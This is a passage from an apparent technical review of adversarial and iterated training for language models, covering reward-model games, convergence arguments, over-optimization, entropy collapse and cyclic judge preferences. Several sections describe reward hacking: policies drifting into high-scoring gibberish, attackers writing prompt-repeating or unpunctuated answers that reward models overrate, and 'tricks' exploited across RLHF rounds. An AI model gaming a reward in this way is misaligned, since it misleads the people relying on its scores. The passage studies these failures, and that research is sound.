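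A few steps later, pooling can bias the reward. If the student reaches the teacher's 80% while the pool is still even, the mixture is 65% A. The gap is then 0.77 when it should be zero, so the reward pushes the student past its target. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling makes the learned reward more accurate only if it reduces variance by enough to outweigh this kind of bias. They assume that it does, but do not measure it.

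Keeping the pool small limits the bias. It holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for the last 16 steps, whereas RARO keeps everything. But a strategy that disappeared for more than 16 steps would also drop out of the pool, so a small pool offers little protection against a slow cycle.

Before each of 748 updates in one primary run, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student:

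| Discriminator accuracy | GAD | With persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over training | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

Training was smoother with the pool, but this is weak evidence about cycling. Ma and colleagues caution that successive measurements aren't independent and that each discriminator faced a different student. The standard deviation also mixes swings with any gradual trend, and there were only six dips out of 748, which a single bad stretch could explain.

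The mean accuracies are more informative about equilibrium. At equilibrium in the unrestricted game, the discriminator should be right only half the time, but it was right about 90% of the time in both runs. The student's limited capacity and the KL penalty may move the equilibrium accuracy away from 50%. Even so, accuracy this high shows that the student was still far from copying the teacher.

The pool raised the finished models' average score over four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points compared with GAD, using the same number of discriminator examples. This range covers two student models and three judges. All 24 comparisons favored the pool, though they aren't independent because they share prompts and models.

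### APRM and its convergence argument

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, go further and argue that their game converges. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In their method, APRM, a generator takes a correct step and rewrites it so that it contains an error, and the reward model has to detect the error. An automatic checker compares the rewritten step with the original to decide whether it is really wrong. The payoffs are:

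| | Generator earns | Reward model earns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, accepted | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Correct step, accepted | −1 | 1 |
| Correct step, rejected | −1 | −1 |

The two players' payoffs sum to 0, 1, 0 and −2, so the game is not zero-sum. Each player's objective also includes a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, both with a coefficient of 0.01.

To argue for convergence, Juneja and colleagues first note that the penalties make each player's utility strongly concave in its own strategy, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount. They then conclude that the game as a whole is strongly monotone, and optimistic gradient steps are known to converge geometrically in such games.

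Strong monotonicity is a condition on both players' gradients together. Let $F(z)$ list the negative gradient of each player's utility with respect to its own strategy. The condition requires, for some $\mu > 0$ and all pairs of strategies $z$ and $z'$,

$$\langle F(z) - F(z'),\, z - z'\rangle \ge \mu\,\|z-z'\|^2.$$

Strong concavity in each player's own strategy doesn't imply this. Take the utilities

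$$u_1 = -\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 + kxy, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2 + kxy.$$

The first payoff is strongly concave in $x$ and the second in $y$, for any $\tau > 0$. Here $F = (\tau x - ky,\; \tau y - kx)$. For the points $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, the left side of the condition is $2(\tau - k)$. This is negative when $k > \tau$, so the game is then not even monotone.

The failure also shows up in training. If both players start at the same positive value, each one's increase pushes the other to increase too, and the penalty is too weak to stop them. With $\tau = 0.1$, $k = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each plain gradient step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium at zero by 1.09. Each optimistic step multiplies it by about 1.098, so after 100 steps the players are more than 11,000 times as far away as when they started. If we restrict both choices to between −1 and 1, the players end up at a corner.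 The game then has three equilibria, at $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, whereas a strongly monotone game has only one.

In a zero-sum game the step would be valid. If the second player's term is $-kxy$ instead of $kxy$, the cross terms cancel and the left side is $\tau\|z-z'\|^2$ however large $k$ is. This is why a KL penalty can stabilize the preference games of Nash-MD and EGPO. With coefficients $k_1$ and $k_2$ for the two players, the condition holds only if the penalty strength $\tau$ is greater than $|k_1+k_2|/2$, which measures the part of the interaction that isn't zero-sum.

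APRM's payoffs are more favorable to convergence than the counterexample's. On wrong steps, the reward model's payoff is one minus twice the generator's. Halving the reward model's utility doesn't change its incentives, and it makes this part of the game zero-sum up to a constant. This doesn't hold for correct steps, where the reward model's verdict affects its own payoff but not the generator's. Since the generator always loses a point for a correct step, it should learn to avoid writing them, so they may matter little late in training. A convergence proof would have to use this structure, but the published proof assumes monotonicity instead.

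The theorem also describes a different game from the one in the experiments. In the theorem's utilities, the reward model classifies only the generator's steps. Without penalties, a generator that always writes errors and a reward model that rejects everything are at equilibrium. Training in the experiments avoids this useless outcome because half of the reward model's examples are correct steps from reference solutions.

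The penalties can also lose their concavity when written in terms of network weights. For a policy that shows heads with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, the entropy bonus is concave in that probability everywhere, but it stops being concave in $\theta$ once either side is more than about 82% likely. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge the difference between policies and weights and say that they don't claim to find the equilibrium. Even in the space of probabilities, the theorem needs gradients that change at a bounded rate, and the gradient of a KL penalty changes at an unbounded rate as a probability approaches zero.

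The experiments measure how useful the reward model is. Juneja and colleagues trained both players from Llama-3.1-8B, updating one for five steps while the other stayed frozen. They also showed the reward model errors from past versions of the generator, to prevent forgetting. Other models then solved problems with the trained reward model guiding their choice of steps. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, the results on three benchmarks were:

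| Version of APRM | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| No bonus for randomness | 80.9% |
| No optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Neither | 78.4% |

Optimistic updates appear to help a good deal. Across five benchmarks and four solvers, Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest trained alternative, but an unweighted average of their individual scores gives about 2.3. The paper gives no error bars for these figures. It also does not report how close the players came to equilibrium, so the gain could have come from something other than reduced rotation.

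One example suggests that the generator improved. On a dice problem, it miscounted the odd faces at step 500 and misread the question at step 1,000. By step 3,000, its only error was averaging two probabilities without weighting them.

### Training against a finished attacker

Adv-RM avoids simultaneous learning. Bukharin and colleagues freeze the reward model they want to harden, $R_1$, and train an attacker to write answers that it overrates. No automatic checker exists for open-ended answers, so they use disagreement with a second reward model, $R_2$, as a sign of poor quality. The attacker earns

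$$\begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, $\lambda$ is usually above 1, and the constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. They then pair about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary answers, mark the ordinary answers as preferred, add the pairs to the human comparisons, and train a new reward model from scratch.

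This game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker's payoff depends on the second reward model, and the new reward model minimizes a loss on human comparisons as well as on attacks. The players could still cycle from round to round if a new reward model lost its resistance to old attacks. Bukharin and colleagues guard against this by keeping earlier attacks in the training data.

The attacks worked on strong reward models. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100% of the tested pairs for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion, with 50 samples per model. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to answers without punctuation.

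Adv-RM's attack no longer succeeded after two rounds of hardening. Each round trains an attacker against a frozen reward model, so Adv-RM includes a test against a fresh opponent, which RARO, GAD and APRM lack. A better attacker might still succeed, because this one gets little reward for a bad answer that both reward models overrate.

The hardened reward model then stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic test with a known true reward, the policy's peak performance was only slightly better than with an ordinary reward model, and the main benefit was that performance didn't deteriorate afterwards. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

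### Removing the game by solving one side

PET is exactly zero-sum and has the payoff given earlier for a pessimistic reward model. Xu and colleagues avoid the instability of training two players by choosing a policy whose best response they already know.

They restrict the policy to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a fixed base model and keeps the one with the highest score. If $r$ is the reward that counts, no other way of scoring the $n$ answers does better than $r$ itself. The inner maximum therefore has a known solution, and the game becomes a single minimization:

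$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le n} r(x,y_i)\Big] - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_R(r).$$

All three terms are convex in the scores, because a maximum of linear functions is convex. The algorithm alternates between sampling answers with the current reward model and updating that model, but this amounts to stochastic gradient descent on one function. It therefore avoids the cycling that can arise between two players, although sampling noise can make it fluctuate, and with a neural network it can stop at a poor local minimum.

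Suppose the base model and the reference both give answers A and B equally often, $n = 2$, and labelers prefer A 80% of the time. If the scores differ by $d$, the higher-scoring of two samples scores $|d|/4$ more than the reference on average. An ordinary reward model would learn a gap of 1.39. With $\lambda = 1$, the pessimistic model learns a gap of 0.20, and it would score the two answers equally if labelers preferred A less than 75% of the time. With $\lambda = 5$, it learns a gap of 1.10. The pessimistic model drops weakly supported preferences first, which helps against reward hacking but also discards some real information.

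On a summarization dataset, best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues then froze the pessimistic model and trained a policy on it by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the dataset's answers but generally did as well as or better than DPO and two other methods.

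The reward model was trained to give pessimistic scores to answers that the base model produces in $n$ attempts. The last step, reinforcement learning without a penalty, can lead the policy to answers that the base model would almost never produce, and the reward model's scores for those answers are untested.

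## Instability in RLHF without an explicit adversary

Ordinary RLHF freezes its reward model before the policy starts to train, so it has only one learner, but it is still unstable. *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that policies drift into high-scoring gibberish or lose earlier skills, even with careful settings. Rotation between two players can't explain these failures.

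### Over-optimization and length growth

With a fixed reward $r$, multiplicative weights passes through the policies $\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta t\, r(y)}$. These are the closed-form solutions of penalized RLHF with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$, so longer training is equivalent to a weaker penalty. In continuous time, each answer's log-probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_t(y) = \eta\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\big).$$

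The average reward never falls, because its rate of change is $\eta$ times the variance of the reward. An answer therefore gains probability only until the average reaches that answer's reward, and once its probability starts to fall, it never rises again. This rules out cycling, which would require answers that had declined to regain probability.

*Reward over-optimization* follows this pattern. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, the policy almost always keeps improving by the learned reward, while its quality by human preferences improves for a while and then often declines. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.99% of the time, and a bad one that the reward model overrates 0.01% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1:

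| $\eta t$ | Good answer | Overrated answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3.3 | 74.1% | 2.1% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 82.7% | 12.3% | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

With more answers, the true reward could have several peaks as one overrated answer replaces another, but the replaced answers would not return.

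Length growth is the most familiar case. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), standard DPO reaches its best win rate within a few hundred steps, after which only the KL divergence and the average length keep rising. With a length penalty, the win rate improves throughout training and ends higher, with answers almost half as long. If an opponent had been driving the growth, it would eventually have learned to penalize long answers, and the length would have fallen again. Answers also grew without a reversal when GAD's discriminator was frozen.

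A single optimizer with momentum can overshoot the minimum and swing back and forth. On a quadratic loss with momentum of 0.9, however, these swings halve in size about every 13 steps, so they can't sustain a slow cycle.

### Entropy collapse and sudden blow-ups

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over answers. *STARE* (2026), a method that reweights individual tokens to keep entropy stable, derives a threshold weight below which entropy falls. The threshold rises as entropy drops, so ordinary GRPO, which keeps the weight at 1, gets further below it at every step. In this approximation, the entropy collapse reinforces itself and doesn't reverse.

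Low entropy can occur in a cycle as well as after a collapse, since multiplicative weights also spends long stretches on nearly pure strategies. In a game, the opponent eventually makes the favored answer lose, and entropy rises again as the policy switches to another answer, whereas after a collapse it stays low.

Entropy can also swing repeatedly when there is no game. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports a recurring pattern in language models trained as agents, with one optimizer and no adversary. As the policy concentrates on successful sequences of actions, the model's internal representations of those sequences become more similar, which triggers a burst of entropy. The burst makes the policy's behavior more varied, which lowers the similarity and lets the policy concentrate again. Multiplicative weights on a fixed reward can't produce this cycle because it adjusts each answer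 separately, whereas updating a network on one answer also changes similar ones. Some bursts do lasting damage. In one run with Llama3.2-1B on a simulated shopping task, the reward fell to zero after a burst.

Noisy gradients can cause a more abrupt failure. Take a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, and suppose the gradient noise has variance $v$ times the squared distance from the minimum. Each step multiplies the expected squared distance by

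$$(1-\eta h)^2 + \eta^2 v,$$

which is below 1 when $\eta < 2h/(h^2+v)$. With $h = 1$, raising $v$ from 0 to 19 lowers the largest stable step from 2 to 0.1. Above the limit the distance grows exponentially, and below it training is stable. On the payoff $xy$ with simultaneous updates, by contrast, no step size stops the outward drift, so a cure by smaller steps suggests noise or overshooting, unless a penalty or curvature already damps the game.

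Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of instability in *Nemotron-Cascade* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, led to better code but sometimes made entropy explode. The reward came from running the code, so there was no opponent and no learned reward model for the model to exploit.

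### Reward error in Nemotron-Cascade

The same work contains a useful comparison of reward models. Wang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by RLHF with a frozen reward model of the same size. They report the best checkpoint before each run collapsed, scored on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended prompts. The style-controlled score separates substance from features such as length:

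| Training setup with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, plus reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Averaging within each answer first keeps long answers from dominating the update. Reward shaping rescales the scores for each prompt and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1, so one extreme score can't dominate either. All three runs in the table used the KL penalty, so the extension from 350 to 950 steps can be attributed to the other two changes, though Wang and colleagues recommend the penalty when training collapses early. The last 400 steps raised the ordinary score but not the style-controlled one, so some of that gain may come from style.

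With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures. A run with the simpler loss and no KL penalty scored 91.0 on ArenaHard, compared with 90.0 for a run with all the measures.

Both reward models were frozen, so neither could react to the policy. The larger one gave more accurate and consistent scores, which left the policy fewer errors to exploit. The two experiments also used different policies, but a further comparison varied only the reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while with the largest one answer length was much more stable. This difference would be expected if errors in the reward model caused the instability. A KL penalty damps rotation in a game, but it also limits over-optimization, so its stabilizing effect is not evidence of a game.

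Peng and colleagues found that their reward model scored answers to coding tasks and to ordinary questions in very different ranges, which can lead a policy to answer ordinary questions in the style of code. They proposed a reward model that measures how much better an answer is than the policy's expected answer to the same prompt, which keeps scores on a similar scale across tasks.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

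*Iterated RLHF* makes the reward model a second, slower learner by refitting it to the latest policy's answers between rounds. If round $k$ uses all the data so far, its two training steps are

$$r_k = \arg\min_r \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}_R(r;\mathcal{D}_j), \qquad \pi_k = \arg\max_\pi\; V_{r_k}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_j$ holds comparisons between answers from $\pi_{j-1}$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy that the round starts from. This is slow alternating best response, in which each player trains to completion while the other stays frozen.

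The reward model is trained to fit the labelers' choices, not to lower the policy's score, so the game isn't zero-sum. If a scalar reward describes those choices and the comparisons cover every answer, the best fit doesn't depend on the policy, and the loop settles after one round.

A cycle can arise when data are missing. Suppose the policy can exploit two tricks, A and B, and the reward model overrates a trick unless its training data contain examples of it. It overrates A slightly more than B, and both more than an honest answer:

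| Round | Policy, if the reward model sees only the latest data | Policy, if it sees all data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trick A | trick A |
| 2 | trick B | trick B |
| 3 | trick A | honest answer |
| 4 | trick B | honest answer |

If training keeps all the earlier data, the policy can exploit each flaw in the reward model only once. The reward model then responds to the policy's whole history, as a player in fictitious play responds to an opponent's past moves.

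In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) investigated whether repeating the RLHF loop eliminates over-optimization, postpones it or leads to a recurring cycle. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human labelers, so they could measure the true reward throughout. Each round used preferences on 1,000 prompts and ran for 6,000 reinforcement-learning steps, and most setups were repeated with eight random seeds.

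When every round restarted from the original fine-tuned model, over-optimization shrank each round, but the gains leveled off after the third and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the latest comparisons also gave a large improvement over the first round, contrary to what the example with two tricks predicts. With real answers, a reward model probably learns something general about bad answers, so each trick doesn't have to reappear in its training data.

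Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked much worse. In a setup that sampled a fixed amount of data from all rounds, the policy over-optimized again in round two, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy too predictable to recover even with a better reward model. Another method started each round from a point partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. It improved steadily on average, but the most over-optimized runs did not recover.

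These are signs of lasting damage rather than a cycle. However, the published curves show only rewards, not whether particular tricks returned. Scoring the answers of all four policies with all four reward models would test this and require only 16 comparisons. If old tricks were coming back, the round-three reward model would overrate round-one answers that the round-two reward model had learned to score low.

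### Iterated DPO

*Iterated DPO* has no separate reward model to refit. Like Direct Nash Optimization, it applies the DPO loss to fresh answers from the latest model, which usually becomes the new reference. Performance often peaks after a few rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, the length-controlled win rate of standard iterated DPO against GPT-4.1-nano was 28.7% after two rounds and 23.4% after three. When the reference was a simple average of the earlier models, the win rate rose to 31.6% in the third round. It rose to 38.8% when the weights for those models were learned.

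Averaging should help if the policy is rotating. But an averaged reference also keeps the policy closer to its earlier versions, which limits over-optimization. Three rounds are too few to distinguish rotation from over-optimization.

Reusing the same prompts in each round is another possible cause. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also found a drop in the third round, both for its own method and for one that uses a language model as the judge, and suggests that this reuse may be responsible. As the model improves, more of the problems become too easy to teach it anything, while it never produces a correct answer to the hardest ones, so there is no answer to prefer. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) split a mathematics dataset into five parts, used a new part in each round, and found consistent improvement.

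More rounds can also strengthen a bias in the judge. *AIPO* (2024) split a fixed amount of data into different numbers of rounds. Using more, smaller rounds raised peak performance and made training more stable, but it also made answers longer.

The most direct evidence on whether old behavior returns comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then ran repeated rounds of DPO. The preferred answers came from the previous round's model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each round continued from the last, the traits grew stronger and in some runs became extreme. For the mystical trait, sentences had become very short by the fourth round. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. With a constant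 learning rate and a large dataset, the trait did grow, but it stopped growing after the second round.

The traits did not weaken and then return, but the design made that unlikely. Every comparison favored the newer model over the same original one, so training always pushed in the same direction. Roe and colleagues also tried a variant that took the rejected answers from the model two rounds earlier, which is closer to a game because the opponent changes along with the policy.

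### Separating other causes from rotation

When a run oscillates, the simplest way to test whether the oscillation depends on a game is to freeze one player. On the payoff $xy$ with $y$ frozen, $x$ moves steadily in one direction and doesn't come back. If an attacker or a reward model stops learning and the policy still returns to old behavior, the oscillation has a single-player cause. The entropy bursts in agent training would continue under this test. A decline alone is not informative, because a policy may also get worse by over-optimizing against a frozen reward model.

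A second test changes how fast the players learn relative to each other. With separate small step sizes on $xy$, a full turn takes about

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{\eta_x\eta_y}}$$

steps, and the adversary's swings are $\sqrt{\eta_y/\eta_x}$ times as large as the policy's. At 0.1 for both players, a turn takes 63 steps. Quadrupling only the adversary's step size shortens the turn to about 31 steps and makes the adversary's swings twice as large as the policy's. A swing that arises within the policy alone should keep its period. In iterated RLHF, a developer could instead change how many policy steps pass between updates of the reward model.

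Four other causes need tests of their own:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if this is the cause | Result under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Train a saved policy on unrelated preferences for the length of one swing | It loses its resistance to old attacks | It keeps most of it |
| Changing data | Repeat the run with the prompts in a different order | The swings follow the prompts | The swings keep their timing |
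| Evaluation noise | Test the same checkpoints on new prompts | The pattern disappears | The pattern repeats |
| Learning-rate schedule | Keep the learning rate constant | The swings stop | The swings continue |

Forgetting occurs without an opponent. Peng and colleagues tested a 176-billion-parameter model on examples it had handled well before RLHF, and its win rate against its earlier self fell during 100 steps of training. They reduced the decline by mixing good answers from the starting model into the training data. Even if this kind of rehearsal stops a swing, forgetting may not have caused it, because replaying old examples can also end a cycle between two players, as keeping all the data did for tricks A and B.

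Evaluation noise is easy to underestimate. With 800 prompts, a win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If three rounds produce equally good models, the best of the three scores will on average be about 1.3 points too high, so the next model will tend to look worse even if it is just as good. Noise can also create cycles in a cross-play matrix. When three models are equally good and chance decides each matchup, the results form a cycle one time in four. Four such checkpoints contain four groups of three, so on average one group will form a cycle.

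Restarting the learning-rate schedule every round can make the policy's scores swing with a period of exactly one round, because the policy moves quickly early in the round and hardly at all at the end. If a constant learning rate is too unstable, a developer can double the length of a round, which should double the period of swings caused by the schedule.

### How intransitive the judges are

The judge's preferences determine how much rotation is possible in a preference game. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a scalar reward can reproduce the majority's choices among a set of answers if and only if those choices contain no cycle. Rotation requires such a cycle, and it also requires that no single answer beats all the others.

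Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the log-odds of each preference into a difference between two scalar scores and a cyclic remainder. The remainder is what could drive rotation. In a circle of three answers where each beats the next with probability $\frac12 + m$, plain self-play turns by about $\eta m/\sqrt3$ radians per round near equilibrium, for small steps. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ toward an even mix, each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

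$$(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \tfrac13\eta^2m^2.$$

For the two-to-one preferences used earlier, $m = 1/6$, so a penalty of 0.01 damps the rotation only if $\eta$ is below about 2. For preferences of 52% to 48%, the limit on $\eta$ is about 86.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the best estimate of how cyclic human judges' preferences are, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with few votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a scalar score was correct and all cycles came from sampling noise. Only 0.8% of the simulations produced a share that large. When ties counted as half a win, this figure rose to 6%, so the evidence for real cycles was weaker.

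The excess is real but small. After correcting for noise, Xing roughly estimates that the best scalar score loses 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing approximates the loss in nats as one eighth of the mean squared cyclic log-odds, which gives a typical cyclic log-odds of 0.085, enough to shift an even contest to about 52% to 48%. If preferences among three answers were cyclic to that degree, self-play at $\eta = 10$ would take about 55 rounds to complete one cycle, compared with 8 for two-to-one preferences. Iterated training runs of three or four rounds would therefore show almost no cycling.

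This estimate averages over many prompts and voters, which can hide strong cycles on individual prompts or create cycles that no single voter has. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle in an earlier set of 33,000 Arena conversations, but it involved three models from the lower half of the ranking. A policy that can produce better answers than all three need not cycle among them.

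*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) measured how often model judges' preferences were intransitive on individual prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on which three models it compared, and the rate was highest when the models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. After averaging over prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. This result is reassuring for leaderboards but less informative about training, where the policy can choose a different answer for each prompt.

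More recent judges seem to produce fewer cycles when ties are allowed. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, on school texts and student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of the groups of three for every judge on both datasets. Nearly all the inconsistencies involved ties, such as when a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. The 5% to 15% rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* come from judges that had to pick a winner, which can make ties look like cycles. However, the judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters* rated texts on a single quality, such as readability, which should produce few cycles anyway.

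*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on moral dilemmas against a condition that holds in any preference model with one hidden score per option and independent noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The violations were larger than chance would explain, so not all inconsistency is noise. But such violations needn't produce rotation. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 70% of the time, the condition fails but A is still the best answer.

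Cycles matter most among the best answers to a prompt, since a trained policy chooses among those. Xu and colleagues cite research on strategy games in which cycles are most common at middling skill and rarer among the strongest strategies. If language models follow the same pattern, cycling should fade as a policy improves. One could test this by comparing every pair among a dozen strong answers 100 times each, which takes 6,600 judgments per prompt. The standard error of each win rate would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a cycle in which each answer beats the next two to one, but not one in which each wins 52% to 48%.
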